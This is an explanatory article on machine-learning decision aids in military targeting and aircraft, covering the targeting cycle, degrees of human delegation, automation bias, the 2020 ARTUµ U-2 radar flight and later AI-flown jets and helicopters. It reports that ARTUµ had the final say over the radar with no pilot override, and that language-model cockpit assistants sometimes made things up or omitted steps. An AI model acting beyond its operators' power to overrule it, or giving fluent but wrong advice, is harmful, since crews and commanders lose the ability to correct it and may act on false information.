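# Machine-learning decision aids in military aircraft and targeting

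## What is a machine-learning decision aid in military command?

A machine-learning decision aid is software that uses patterns learned from data to sort information or recommend an action, but leaves the decision to a person. Armed forces use such software in command and control, the work of deciding what forces do and directing them as they do it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022) breaks that work into five questions: who commands, which forces, when, where and how. Decision aids belong mostly to the "how", along with the sensors, computers and radio links that bring information to a commander and transmit orders. The main attraction is speed. US defence officials have argued that future wars may require decisions within hours, minutes or even seconds, while their existing process takes several days.

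### From a sighting to a strike

The targeting cycle is the sequence of steps from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. In the slower US version, deliberate targeting, staffs study known targets, rank them and schedule strikes. The faster version, dynamic targeting, handles targets that turn up during the current operation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides dynamic targeting into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. For example, a drone's camera might pass over a truck parked under trees in an area where the staff expect mobile missile launchers.

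To *find* the truck, an intelligence analyst has to notice it in the video and decide whether it deserves more attention. The analyst can send it on for immediate work, hand it to the planners who handle deliberate targeting, keep looking or drop it. If the object turns out to be protected, staff can add it to the no-strike list of places, such as schools and hospitals, that forces may not attack.

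In the *fix* step, analysts aim other sensors at the spot. A sensor here means any source that detects possible targets, such as a radar, a drone camera or a satellite. The analysts need an exact location and a positive identification, meaning one based on observed characteristics such as the truck's shape or electronic emissions. They also estimate how long the truck will stay there. Sensor operators then *track* it. If they lose it behind a building, they normally have to repeat the fix step, because the truck that comes out may be a different one.

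Most of the judgement comes in the step that doctrine calls *target*. Operations staff check that striking the truck fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, and that no list restricts it. Someone estimates the harm to nearby civilians. Weapons specialists work out which munition would be effective, and planners propose one or more shooters, which are units or platforms that can strike, such as a gun battery, an aircraft or a ship. A commander, or an officer with delegated authority, approves one option. The Joint Chiefs acknowledge that this step can take a long time.

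To *engage*, a controller sends the order to the chosen unit, and the crew must receive and understand it. Crew and controllers keep checking the target until the end in case, for example, a bus pulls up beside it. Analysts then *assess* the result by confirming whether the weapon hit and making a first estimate of the damage. This is generally not enough information to recommend a second strike unless the first clearly missed.

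Allies work in much the same way. An Italian reservation in NATO (2016) targeting doctrine sets out nearly the same sequence, with an extra "exploit" step, and also puts positive identification at the fix step.

The Joint Chiefs note that finding, fixing, tracking and assessing rely heavily on sensors, while targeting and engaging take more labour and decisions. The software has divided in roughly the same way, with image recognition used for the sensor-heavy steps and recommendation tools for choosing a weapon. The steps can also merge without any AI. When a single aircraft carries both the sensor and the weapon, its crew may go from finding a target to engaging it with a much shorter approval process. A claim that a tool has sped up the cycle could therefore mean that people did one of these jobs faster or that they stopped doing it.

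### How much people hand over

Software can take on more or less of this work. Four degrees of delegation cover most cases:

| Degree | What the software does about the truck | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts information | Flags the truck among hours of video | Works out what it is and what to do about it |
| Recommends an action | Proposes that a particular battery fire on it | Accepts, changes or rejects the proposal |
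| Acts unless stopped | Begins the attack | Watches, and can halt it |
| Acts alone within set limits | Picks out and attacks trucks of a given type in a given area | Sets the limits beforehand |

A decision aid sorts or recommends. If the force requires a person to approve every strike, the aid is used with a *human in the loop*. Software that acts unless a supervisor stops it has a *human on the loop*. If software acts alone within limits after someone switches it on, it has neither.

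The official US categories are similar. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This includes "operator-supervised" weapons, which a person can monitor and stop. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, "human in the loop" roughly matches the semi-autonomous category, and "human on the loop" is closest to the operator-supervised one.

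Decision aids fit these categories badly. The department's directive does not apply to systems that are not weapon systems, which would seem to exclude a program on a headquarters computer that ranks targets and fires nothing. But its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes software that points out possible targets to an operator or prioritizes selected ones. The directive could therefore cover a recognition model in a missile launcher but not the same model in a map display. According to Just Security, it is unclear how the directive treats AI that proposes courses of action, meaning plans for which forces do what, when and with which weapons. President Trump signed a memorandum on military AI on 5 June 2026 that gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

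Where a system sits on the scale depends on how it is used as well as how it is engineered. The US company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, and the drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each attack, which puts a human in the loop. The two arrangements differ by a setting and a rule, both of which a force under pressure could change.

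Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the US commander in the 2026 war with Iran, as saying that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". If so, the AI tools in that war sorted information and made recommendations. The statement leaves out how long people had to review a recommendation before approving it, and whether they saw any other evidence.

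### Four techniques

"AI" in a military announcement can mean several quite different things, and one technique that often sits alongside them involves no learning at all.

**Computer vision** finds objects in images. Developers train a model on many pictures in which people have marked the trucks and launchers, adjusting its internal numbers until its marks agree with the human ones. Armies want this because they collect far more imagery than people can review. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites an estimate by a satellite company's chief technology officer that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's pictures. In Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-supported targeting software, a yellow box appears around each possible target, and an analyst confirms or rejects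 the label. A detection usually comes with a confidence score between 0 and 1 for how strongly the image matches a category, and users can hide detections below a chosen threshold. A score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of being right only if someone has checked the scores against outcomes in similar conditions. When targets are rare, most detections can be false even if the model makes few errors. Suppose 10 of 10,000 trucks are launchers, and a model catches 90% of launchers and wrongly flags 1% of the other trucks. It will box 9 launchers and about 100 other trucks, so each box has about a one in twelve chance of holding a launcher.

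In **reinforcement learning**, a program learns by trial and error rather than from labelled examples. It tries actions, usually in a simulator, gets a numerical reward when things go well, and shifts towards the actions that brought higher rewards. This suits tasks with many linked choices, such as flying an aircraft or steering a sensor, and the program that ran a U-2 spy plane's radar in 2020 grew out of this research. The weak points are the reward and the simulator. If the reward counts launchers found but not the danger to the aircraft, the program isn't trained to keep the aircraft safe.

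**Large language models**, the technology behind chatbots, write text by predicting a likely sequence of words. Chatham House says they will probably be right most of the time, but not all of the time. A wrong answer can be just as fluent as a right one, so a reader in a hurry may miss the error. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, has said that these models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent, draft courses of action and find patterns across thousands of computer-vision detections. CSIS takes his account from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

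In **ordinary optimisation**, a planner defines a good result, such as the shortest time to strike, and sets limits, such as range, fuel and ammunition. The computer then searches for the option that scores best, without learning from data. According to the Congressional Research Service primer, the Pentagon compares this to the ride-hailing company Uber, which matches riders to drivers by distance, travel time and number of passengers. Target-shooter pairing, the choice of which shooter should strike which target with which weapon, is a problem of this type. Public demonstrations of Maven show users comparing strike options by time, distance and fuel. CSIS calls the component that ranks these options a recommendation algorithm but does not say whether it learns from data.

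These differences matter most after a bad strike. If an optimiser chose the wrong battery, an investigator can read the goal and the limits, run the program again on the same inputs and usually find the line at fault. A vision model has no such line, so the investigator has to ask what the training pictures lacked (farm trucks under tarpaulins, perhaps) and who set the threshold. Chatham House describes this risk in general terms, warning that developers may train a model on faulty data or on material unlike what it will process in the field. With reinforcement learning, the investigator would look for the fault in the reward and the simulator. A language model may answer the same question differently the next time, so even reproducing the error can be hard.

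Working systems also chain these techniques together. If a yellow box wrongly marks a farm truck as a target, an optimiser can then pick the best-placed battery to destroy it. Testing the optimiser more thoroughly would not prevent this, because the optimiser would be working correctly.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it as one would check other evidence. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, call its two forms errors of commission and errors of omission. An officer who approves a strike on a farm truck because the software labelled it a launcher makes an error of commission. If an analyst misses a real launcher because the software drew no box around it, that is an error of omission.

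Better software doesn't fix this and may make it worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, in which people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. This seems plausible, since someone who has seen 200 good recommendations in a row has had little practice at catching a bad one.

Direct evidence from soldiers is scarce. Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. Each cadet had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, the cadet then received advice and could change the answer. The advice supposedly came from an algorithm or a human analyst, and it was sometimes wrong. The comparison group was 702 university-educated people of similar age in nine countries, who had done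 the same task in 2022. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer, the cadets followed wrong algorithmic advice an estimated 8.3% of the time, against 18.2% for the comparison group. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told that the adviser, whether machine or person, had been extensively tested.

This is encouraging, but the cadets were students taking a survey, which is very different from working in a command post, and the design could not detect errors of omission. Training may explain the gap between the cadets and the public, but the two groups differ in other ways too. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. That figure deserves less weight because it counts people who did not change their answer, and the totals suggest that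 many of them were already right before they received any advice.

The opposite error, algorithm aversion, means rejecting a machine's output when it is right, and it can also be deadly. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

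*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points to two other biases that affect the use of decision aids in particular. Framing effects occur when the way a choice is presented sways the person choosing, and confirmation bias is the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. Both will matter a good deal when an officer reads a recommendation. They may not matter at all once an autonomous system is shooting down incoming missiles, because nobody is judging each shot. Automation bias can still cause harm earlier, when people decide how much to trust such a system and what limits it needs.

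### Timeline

CSIS is the source for the entries on Maven and Palantir.

- **2017:** The Pentagon founds Project Maven to bring AI to its forces.
- **2020:** An AI program runs the radar of a US Air Force U-2 in flight.
- **January 2023:** The Department of Defense reissues its directive on autonomy in weapon systems.
- **November 2024:** Palantir, which builds Maven Smart System, announces a partnership to put Anthropic's language model Claude on classified networks.
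- **March 2026:** During the war with Iran, a Pentagon memo makes Maven Smart System a formal acquisition programme.
- **June 2026:** President Trump signs the memorandum that orders a review of the 2023 directive.

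## How did an AI come to run the radar of a U-2 spy plane?

On 15 December 2020, a U-2 took off from Beale Air Force Base in California with a program called ARTUµ on board. The name is a pun on R2-D2, the *Star Wars* droid. ARTUµ was an aircrew assistant, meaning software that does or supports a task a crew member would normally do in flight. According to *AI Copilot*, the U.S. Air Force's announcement of the flight, the program was responsible for "sensor employment and tactical navigation" while the pilot, a major with the call sign Vudu, flew the aircraft.

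ARTUµ and Vudu shared one radar, which ARTUµ used to search for enemy missile launchers and Vudu used to watch for hostile aircraft. The mission lasted two and a half hours, according to the news site Breaking Defense. It took place during a simulated missile strike. Aviation Week's *U.S. Air Force Flies U-2 With A.I. Wingman* identified the enemy as a second, competing algorithm.

### The laboratory at Beale

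ARTUµ came from the U-2 Federal Laboratory, which Major Ray Tierney, a U-2 pilot, founded at Beale in October 2019. Defense News' *The tiny tech lab that put AI on a spyplane* (2021) lists five members: Tierney, three civilians with doctorates in machine learning, astrophysics and applied mathematics, and a National Guardsman who had worked for IBM. Its status as a federal laboratory let it build and test software on the aircraft before handing anything to the Air Force's normal purchasing system. The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton also takes credit for ARTUµ. Both claims can be true, because at least two of the lab's scientists worked there under contract through the firm, according to a photo caption in the U.S. Air Force's *ACC’s U-2 Federal Laboratory rapidly integrates Platform One*.

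The lab first had to get modern software running on an aircraft that dates from 1955. On 22 September 2020 it flew a U-2 with Kubernetes, a free program from Google that spreads work across several computers and can start or replace pieces of software automatically. The U.S. Air Force's *U-2 Federal Lab Achieves Flight with Kubernetes* (2020) reported that the system ran machine-learning algorithms on four onboard computers without disturbing the flight or mission systems.

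Will Roper, then the Air Force's head of acquisition, next challenged Tierney to update a U-2's software in mid-flight. The lab took two days and 22 hours. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force performs first ever code change on a flying U-2* (2020) dates the flight to 16 October, which fits Roper's post about it, but a correction to C4ISRNET's *The Air Force updated the software on one of its oldest aircraft* (2020) gives 18 October. One of the two updates added a small program that wrote time-stamped text to a file, and the other installed what Roper called improved target recognition algorithms. The Aviationist was unsure how much had changed and thought the procedure looked more like a configuration change than a code change.

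In mid-November, Roper set the lab a second challenge, to build an AI copilot. In a talk the day before the flight, covered in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *U-2 Flies with Artificial Intelligence as Its Co-Pilot*, he argued that without AI to help sort the "dizzying" data in a cockpit, the best operator in the world could lose to a mediocre one who had it. Defense News reported that the lab was ready in about a month. Booz Allen Hamilton's *Booz Allen Helps U.S. Air Force Give Flight to AI Copilot* says the work took under 40 days.

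### How MuZero works

The lab had only five weeks, so it adapted an existing algorithm, MuZero, which the Google-owned company DeepMind had developed to play games and published a year earlier. DeepMind told the journalist Jeremy Kahn that it had no role in the project, had licensed nothing to the Air Force and had learned of ARTUµ from the press (*Air Force A.I. test raises concerns over killer robots*, 2020).

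DeepMind's previous program, AlphaZero, was given the rules of chess, so it could work out exactly which position would follow any move. MuZero has to learn what follows from each action. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes a neural network with three parts. The first turns recent observations, such as a board position or the last 32 frames of a video game, into a set of numbers called the hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the next hidden state and any points scored on the way. The third takes a hidden state and estimates which actions are promising (the policy) and how well things will go from there (the value). The hidden state only has to contain whatever makes these predictions accurate, so it need not resemble a board.

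Before each move, MuZero uses this model to try out possible futures, 800 times in a board game and 50 times in a video game. The trials form a branching tree. At each branch the program follows the action with the highest score on a formula that is, very nearly,

$$Q + 1.25 \times P \times \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

Here *Q* is the action's average result on a scale from 0 to 1, *P* is the policy's initial estimate of its promise, *n* is the number of times the search has tried it, and *N* is the total number of trials for all actions at that branch. Suppose a radar program has to choose between searching the ground and searching the sky, and has run ten trials. It tried the ground nine times, with an average result of 0.6 and an initial estimate of 0.7. It tried the sky once, with a result of 0.5 and an initial estimate of 0.3. The ground scores about 0.88 and the sky about 1.09, so the next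 trial goes to the sky, although its average is lower. The formula keeps the search from settling too early on an option that looked good at first. When the trials run out, the program picks an action at random, weighted towards those the search tried most.

MuZero improves by training on stored games. It returns to positions in them and uses its model to predict five steps ahead. Training then adjusts the network to shrink three errors: between predicted and actual points, between the predicted value and how the game turned out, and between the policy's first guess and the search's final choice. Much of the improvement comes from reducing the third error. The search usually finds a better move than the first guess, so training the policy to match the search improves its guesses and gives the next search a better starting point. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and the Japanese game shogi,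 slightly surpassed it at Go, and beat the previous best method on 42 of 57 Atari video games.

### From a board game to a radar

Running a radar is a little like playing a game, because the radar has limited time and power, and whatever it uses on one task is unavailable for others. *Multifunction Cognitive Radar Task Scheduling Using Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018) had already applied an AlphaZero-style search to scheduling radar tasks, and got close to the best possible schedules with far less computation than an exact method. In *Quality of service based radar resource management using deep reinforcement learning* (2020), a program chooses settings for radar tasks and is rewarded based on how much usefulness each setting adds relative to the resources it uses.

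ARTUµ's builders have described their version only in outline. Booz Allen Hamilton wrote about modifying an open-source algorithm and developing two "sensor-sharing and control games" for it to learn from. In these games, the actions were ways of using the radar instead of moves on a board. Kahn reports Roper as saying that the program gained points for finding enemy targets and lost points if the simulated U-2 was shot down. The score therefore balanced finding targets against protecting the plane, and whoever set the size of the penalty also decided how much danger to the pilot was acceptable in order to find a launcher.

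Some of this needed little change to MuZero, which already handled single-player games and games that award points along the way. Other parts were harder to fit. A missile crew hides its launcher, and Schrittwieser and colleagues note that their method does not directly address games of hidden information such as poker. Their model also predicts a single next state for each action, but a real radar may detect a truck on one pass and miss it on the next. They left that kind of randomness to future work. The lab has not said publicly how it dealt with either problem.

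The larger change was that someone had to build a simulation of the mission. MuZero can learn a game without being given the rules, but it still has to play many thousands of times, and no air force can fly half a million practice missions. ARTUµ learned how launchers, threats and radar behaved from the lab's simulation, including any errors in it. The official figure is "over a half-million computer simulated training iterations". Roper said it was more than a million simulated missions over several weeks, according to Aviation Week's *AI Co-pilot Demo On U-2 Points To Future Applications*. The two figures may measure different things.

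### Who had the last word?

In a Popular Mechanics article quoted in The War Zone's *Artificial Intelligence Takes Control Of A U-2 Spy Plane’s Sensors* (2020), Roper wrote that ARTUµ had the final say on whether the radar searched for missiles or helped to protect the aircraft, and that the pilot could not overrule it. If Vudu wanted to look for fighters while ARTUµ was looking for launchers, Vudu had to wait. Josh Benedetti, an Air Force spokesman, told the Washington Post that the lab had left out a manual override "to provoke thought and learning in the test environment".

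Roper compared ARTUµ's design to a breaker box, in which operators switch the program's access to each part of the aircraft on or off before the flight. For this flight they gave it access only to the radar. Aviation Week points out that this cut ARTUµ off from the receivers that pick up enemy transmissions, which often show a U-2's radar where to look. The restriction may have made the program less effective, but the Air Force cared more at this stage about winning the pilot's trust.

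It is therefore unclear what the official announcement meant by "tactical navigation". The pilot flew the aircraft, and Roper said only that the switches could be set differently for navigating through a field of enemy radars. ARTUµ may have suggested where to go, but it probably did not steer.

Public accounts also don't settle whether the AI controlled a real radar or a simulated one, though the Air Force's wording makes real control more likely. It said that control was "positively handed-off" to the program after takeoff. But Jesse Angle of Booz Allen Hamilton, who was also the lab's technical director, said the AI could "emulate control of sensor systems", and the company's *AI enhances decision making in US military aircraft* describes a "proof-of-concept" on a "notional" mission. The War Zone noted that U-2s do not normally carry a radar for finding aircraft. The latest versions of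 their ground-imaging radar might be able to do it. If not, the pilot's share of the radar work was simulated too.

In the announcement, Roper spoke of "putting AI safely in command of a U.S. military system". This is defensible if the system is the radar. Elsewhere he called ARTUµ the "mission commander", which goes too far for a program that could neither turn the aircraft nor receive data from its other sensors. Vudu told the Washington Post that its role was "very narrow" and that "for the most part I was still very much the pilot in command." On the scale of delegation from the previous section, ARTUµ acted alone within set limits when it divided up the radar's time. In the simulated strike it only sorted information, since by Defense News' account it passed the launchers' locations to the pilot.

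Noel Sharkey, a roboticist and spokesperson for the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, found even this alarming. He told Kahn that the reconnaissance in the exercise helped to select targets for a missile strike, and that letting software direct the lethal step would be only a small further step. He is right that the reconnaissance affected target selection, because whatever the radar misses at the *find* stage never reaches the people who choose targets. His claim that the next step would be small is more debatable, since Roper wrote that the Air Force was not ready for fully autonomous aircraft because adversaries could too easily trick the AI of the time.

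### What one flight can show

The flight showed that a small team could get a learned program working on a very old aircraft within weeks, and that a pilot could fly a training mission while the program managed a shared sensor. Vudu said the program "performed well" on the tasks it was given. But one flight provides very little evidence of reliability, because a program that failed on half its missions would still have an even chance of passing a single test. The Air Force announced that pilot and program had achieved "the mission objectives", but did not say how many launchers there were, how many ARTUµ found or how many false alarms it raised.

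The Air Force had also built the test for the purpose, calling it a "precisely constructed scenario". The role of the second algorithm is a little unclear. Mark Gunzinger of the Mitchell Institute, an air-power think tank, told Breaking Defense that it was probably a proven program that served as a baseline. In the local wing's account, the U.S. Air Force's *Old dog teaches DOD new tricks*, the pilot and ARTUµ worked "against the dynamic algorithm", which makes it sound more like an opponent. Either way, the Air Force published no score.

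A real enemy would do things that the lab had not programmed, such as setting out decoy launchers. Three days after the flight, Roper conceded to reporters that AI trained on games with known rules would be open to such tricks, because people at war do not follow rules so neatly (Hitchens, 2020, *NGAD Likely To Carry AI Copilot; Next Step Certifying Them Flight Ready*). Simulators and real aircraft differ even without an enemy. Popular Science's *Why DARPA put AI at the controls of a fighter jet* reports that when AI programs flew a real fighter jet in late 2022, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA found some differences from the simulated results.

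The Air Force's headline claim, "first military flight with artificial intelligence", is too broad. Its lab had run machine-learning algorithms on a U-2 in September, and Aviation Week reports that an AI pilot had flown on an MQ-9B drone in October. Booz Allen Hamilton's Angle more cautiously called the flight "one of the first known uses" of AI aboard a US military aircraft.

### Did ARTUµ fly again?

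Before leaving office on 20 January 2021, Roper told Defense News that ARTUµ had "a really good chance" of entering operations by about that summer, after perhaps millions more virtual missions, some of them against itself. He also suggested it might fly a Skyborg, a cheap drone then in development. The Air Force considered letting hackers attack the program at a conference in August.

There seems to be no public report that any of this happened, or that ARTUµ made a second flight or entered service. The Air Force could have continued the work in secret. The lab carried on, and by March 2021 it was publicising a different project, the installation of an Air Force software platform on the U-2 in 12 days. Later AI copilots came from other programmes. One obstacle, Roper had said in December, was that the Air Force still had to create a process for deciding when an AI was ready for operations,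 like the one it had for people.

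## What are AI aircrew assistants trusted to do today?

ARTUµ could point a U-2's radar but not steer the aircraft. Since then, developers have let machine-learning programs fly fighter jets, with pilots on board to take back control. As of late 2026, no air force has announced using such a program in regular service. Crews rely on only one system in the table below every day, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). It can take control from the pilot, but it does not use machine learning.

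| System | What it may do | Weapons | What people do | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford emergency assistant | Answers questions from manuals | None | Fly the aircraft and decide what to do | Tested in a simulator and in flight |
| AI agents on the X-62A | Fly the jet in practice dogfights and intercepts | Simulated shots only | Watch, and can switch the agent off | Flight test |
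| AI agents on the VENOM F-16s | Fly the jet between takeoff and landing | No firing reported | Take off, land, and can take over at any time | Flight test since July 2026 |
| Centaur on the Gripen E | Flies the jet in long-range combat and tells the pilot when to fire | Only the pilot can fire | Switch it on, answer its cues, and can take over | Flight test |
| MATRIX on the Black Hawk | Flies the helicopter from takeoff to landing | No firing reported | Supervise from the cockpit or the ground | Army testing |
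| Auto GCAS | Pulls the jet up before it hits the ground | None | Fly the jet, and can override the system | In service since 2014 |

### Advising in an emergency

When a warning light comes on, a pilot normally works through checklists and manuals to find the cause. Stanford University and the US Air Force Test Pilot School have tested an iPad program that searches these documents for the pilot. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages in a set of documents and a language model writes an answer from them. Stanford Report's *Stanford researchers, Air Force partner to test AI copilots* (2026) compares this to an advanced "Ctrl + F". That slightly overstates the similarity, because the language model writes its own words instead of showing the manual's, and can get them wrong. The team says it worked extensively to reduce invented answers, but it has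 given no error rate.

*LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier design from the same group, connected a language model to a flight simulator so that the model's advice could take account of the aircraft's current state and the weather as well as manuals. Stanford has not said whether the iPad version received live data from the aircraft.

The team began in a full-motion simulator, where it could stage failures too dangerous to attempt in the air. Then 24 pilots from the school flew a Learjet 25, a small business jet, through two specially written scenarios, once with the assistant and once without. The researchers wanted to measure the pilots' workload, decisions and ability to diagnose failures with ambiguous symptoms. In January 2026 they were still analysing the results and planned to publish a paper, which does not seem to have appeared. There is therefore no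 public evidence that the assistant made anyone faster or more accurate, and no public list of its wrong answers. The team has used the pilots' feedback to build a new version that can speak and process images.

The paper will need to account for practice, because pilots may do better on a second flight from practice alone. Half of them should have started with the assistant and half without. It will also need to consider that the pilots were test pilot students, according to FlightGlobal, and people learning to find faults in new equipment may be harder to mislead than an ordinary crew. Most importantly, it will need to show what happened when the advice was wrong, because an average over all flights could hide automation bias in those cases.

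In *A Pilot Study*, Arnold, Robertson and colleagues put 23 pilots through simulations of real fatal accidents. An assistant that gave few, simple alerts greatly improved safety, but a naively built one could cause more fatal accidents because its language model made things up. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tested language models on emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit. The models sometimes left out steps when they repeated a task, and they departed from an aircraft's own handbook where it differed from general flying knowledge. A missing step is particularly hard for a pilot to notice because the steps on the screen are all correct.

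Mykel Kochenderfer, who leads the Stanford laboratory, told the California broadcaster KEYT that such assistants could be a promising way to improve safety, but the industry has "a long way to go to further harden the technology".

### Flying a fighter jet

The X-62A, or VISTA, is an F-16 that the Air Force modified to imitate the handling of other aircraft. In December 2022, developers working for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA loaded it with AI programs that had previously flown only simulated F-16s, as DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes. The first practice dogfight against a crewed F-16 followed in September 2023, according to Fortune (2024).

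In the dogfights, the AI agent flew the manoeuvres and the shots were simulated. Pilots on board could switch the agent off. The DARPA programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* that they never had to take control away from it during the 21 flights leading up to the dogfights. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the aircraft came as close as 2,000 feet during the dogfights, at 1,200 miles per hour.

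Hefron declined to say who won the first fights because the results are classified. Fortune reported in May 2024 that some versions were already beating human pilots. Shield AI, one of the developers, has published its performance goals but not its results. According to its *Autonomy for the World*, its agents were supposed to win more than 90% of fights when attacking and die in fewer than 10% when defending.

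One fault that developers have described came from the simulator. The agents had consistently beaten human pilots there, but Hefron said the simulations had no rules on how "not to break the airplane" by overloading its structure. Some of those wins may have depended on turns that a real F-16 could not survive, so the simulated win rate probably overstated the agents' skill. The team added such rules before the flights.

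The other fault appeared in flight, when, according to Shield AI, pilots found its agent too aggressive as it closed in for a gunshot. They suggested limiting its closing speed according to the distance to the other aircraft, and engineers built that constraint into the training. The company reports an immediate improvement in precision and safety but gives no figures. It does not say that anyone had to switch the agent off, so a count of takeovers alone might have missed this fault.

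Until April 2026, the X-62A's agents relied heavily on simulated sensor data, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026). This made their job easier, since a real sensor can lose its target or track the wrong one. In a test called HAVE HEAT, the Air Force fitted the jet with an infrared sensor that tracked a real T-38 training jet. The agent used the sensor's data to fly into position for an attack, making 27 intercepts over eight flights. In Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026), a company executive says this shows the AI can do the job "effectively and reliably".

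"Reliably" is too strong. The announcements don't give the number of failed attempts. Even if there were none, 27 successes in a row would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about one in ten.

Besides its single X-62A, the Air Force now has six F-16s modified for testing under a programme called VENOM (Stars and Stripes, 2026). In July 2026, an AI agent flew one of them for the first time. A test pilot took off, handed over control and took it back for the landing, according to Aerospace America. Smith (2026), in *AI Agent Flies Modified F-16 in DARPA, Air Force VENOM Test*, reports that the pilot can change between human and AI control with a switch. The eventual aim is for several aircraft to fight together at long range.

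### Telling a pilot when to fire

In May and June 2025, the Swedish aircraft maker Saab and the German defence company Helsing flew a Gripen E fighter with an AI agent called Centaur. The flights over the Baltic Sea simulated combat beyond visual range, in which pilots fire at aircraft too far away to see. Once the pilot switched Centaur on, it had full control of the jet's manoeuvres, according to Helsing (2025). The pilot could take back control at any time.

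Centaur did not control the weapons. Helsing's announcement says that Centaur gave fire commands to the pilot, although it also says that the agent "ultimately engages adversaries", which might suggest otherwise. Saab's statement, carried in ASDNews' *Saab Achieves AI Milestone With Gripen E* (2025), says that Centaur "cued the pilot to fire". Neither company reported launching a missile. The pilot was therefore on the loop while Centaur flew the aircraft, but in the loop for any decision to fire.

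It is unclear how well the pilot could check the cue to fire. At these distances the pilot cannot see the target by eye and has to judge the cue from much the same sensor data that the program used. If the sensors have labelled an airliner as a fighter, the pilot and the program may both be wrong. Helsing and Saab have not said how long the pilot had to respond, or what the display showed besides the cue. The same question will come up if pilots take directions from an AI system doing a ground controller's job. Semafor's *US fighter pilots try taking directions from AI for the first time* (2025) says US pilots tried this in August 2025.

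Helsing trained Centaur by reinforcement learning with self-play, in which an agent improves by fighting versions of itself. The company says this gives Centaur decades of virtual combat experience in as little as 24 hours. It also says Centaur already has "human-level capabilities" in complex missions, but it has published no scores to support that. There were only three flights, and Centaur first faced a real Gripen D in the third, using sensor data to track it, according to Breaking Defense. The companies did not say whether Centaur made any errors or whether the pilot intervened.

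The Swedish military's purchasing agency paid for the work as part of its studies of future fighters, so it was research, not an equipment order. Jennings reported in *Saab, Helsing progress Project Beyond to equip Gripen E with AI* that more tests would follow.

### Flying a helicopter

Helicopter tests have gone further in that the pilot can stay on the ground. In 2022, a Black Hawk flew with nobody on board for the first time. Its control system, MATRIX, handled everything from the pre-flight checks to the landing and responded to simulated failures on the way, according to DARPA (2026). The agency funded MATRIX, and Sikorsky, the helicopter's maker, built it.

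In August 2025, a National Guard sergeant who was not a pilot planned and commanded flights by a similar Black Hawk during an exercise in Michigan. The sergeant used a handheld tablet after less than an hour of training, according to *US Soldier Becomes First to Plan and Execute Autonomous Black Hawk Missions* (2025), published by Sikorsky's owner, Lockheed Martin. Defense Daily describes the flights as logistics missions.

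The US Army received its first Black Hawk with MATRIX, the experimental H-60Mx, in March 2026. The system can fly the aircraft alone or under the supervision of a remote crew. The U.S. Department of War's *Army Aviation Takes Major Leap With Delivery of First Autonomous-Ready Black Hawk* calls it "a reliable system, ready for formal military evaluation". But the evaluation would have to show whether it is reliable, and Army pilots had yet to test how well people can control the helicopter from the ground and how well it carries out complex missions by itself. The Army hopes to develop a kit it could install across its whole Black Hawk fleet.

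These flights don't count as evidence for machine learning, because DARPA describes MATRIX as "automation" and none of the official accounts identifies a learned program at the controls. The task is also easier to specify than a dogfight, because a cargo flight has a route and a landing place, and the helicopter was not under attack in these tests.

### Taking control away from the pilot

F-16 pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have lost consciousness under high g-forces, become disoriented or concentrated too hard on a target. These crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*.

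Auto GCAS continually compares the jet's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If it calculates that a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, five times the force of gravity. It acts without the pilot's input, but the pilot can override it. In one case, a student pilot in Arizona passed out during a hard turn and the jet dived. The system began the recovery, and the student woke up and helped complete it.

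Under the design rules described by the U.S. Air Force, the system should activate only at the last moment, when it has to prevent a collision. Fighter pilots often fly low deliberately and would probably lose patience with a system that kept pulling them up early.

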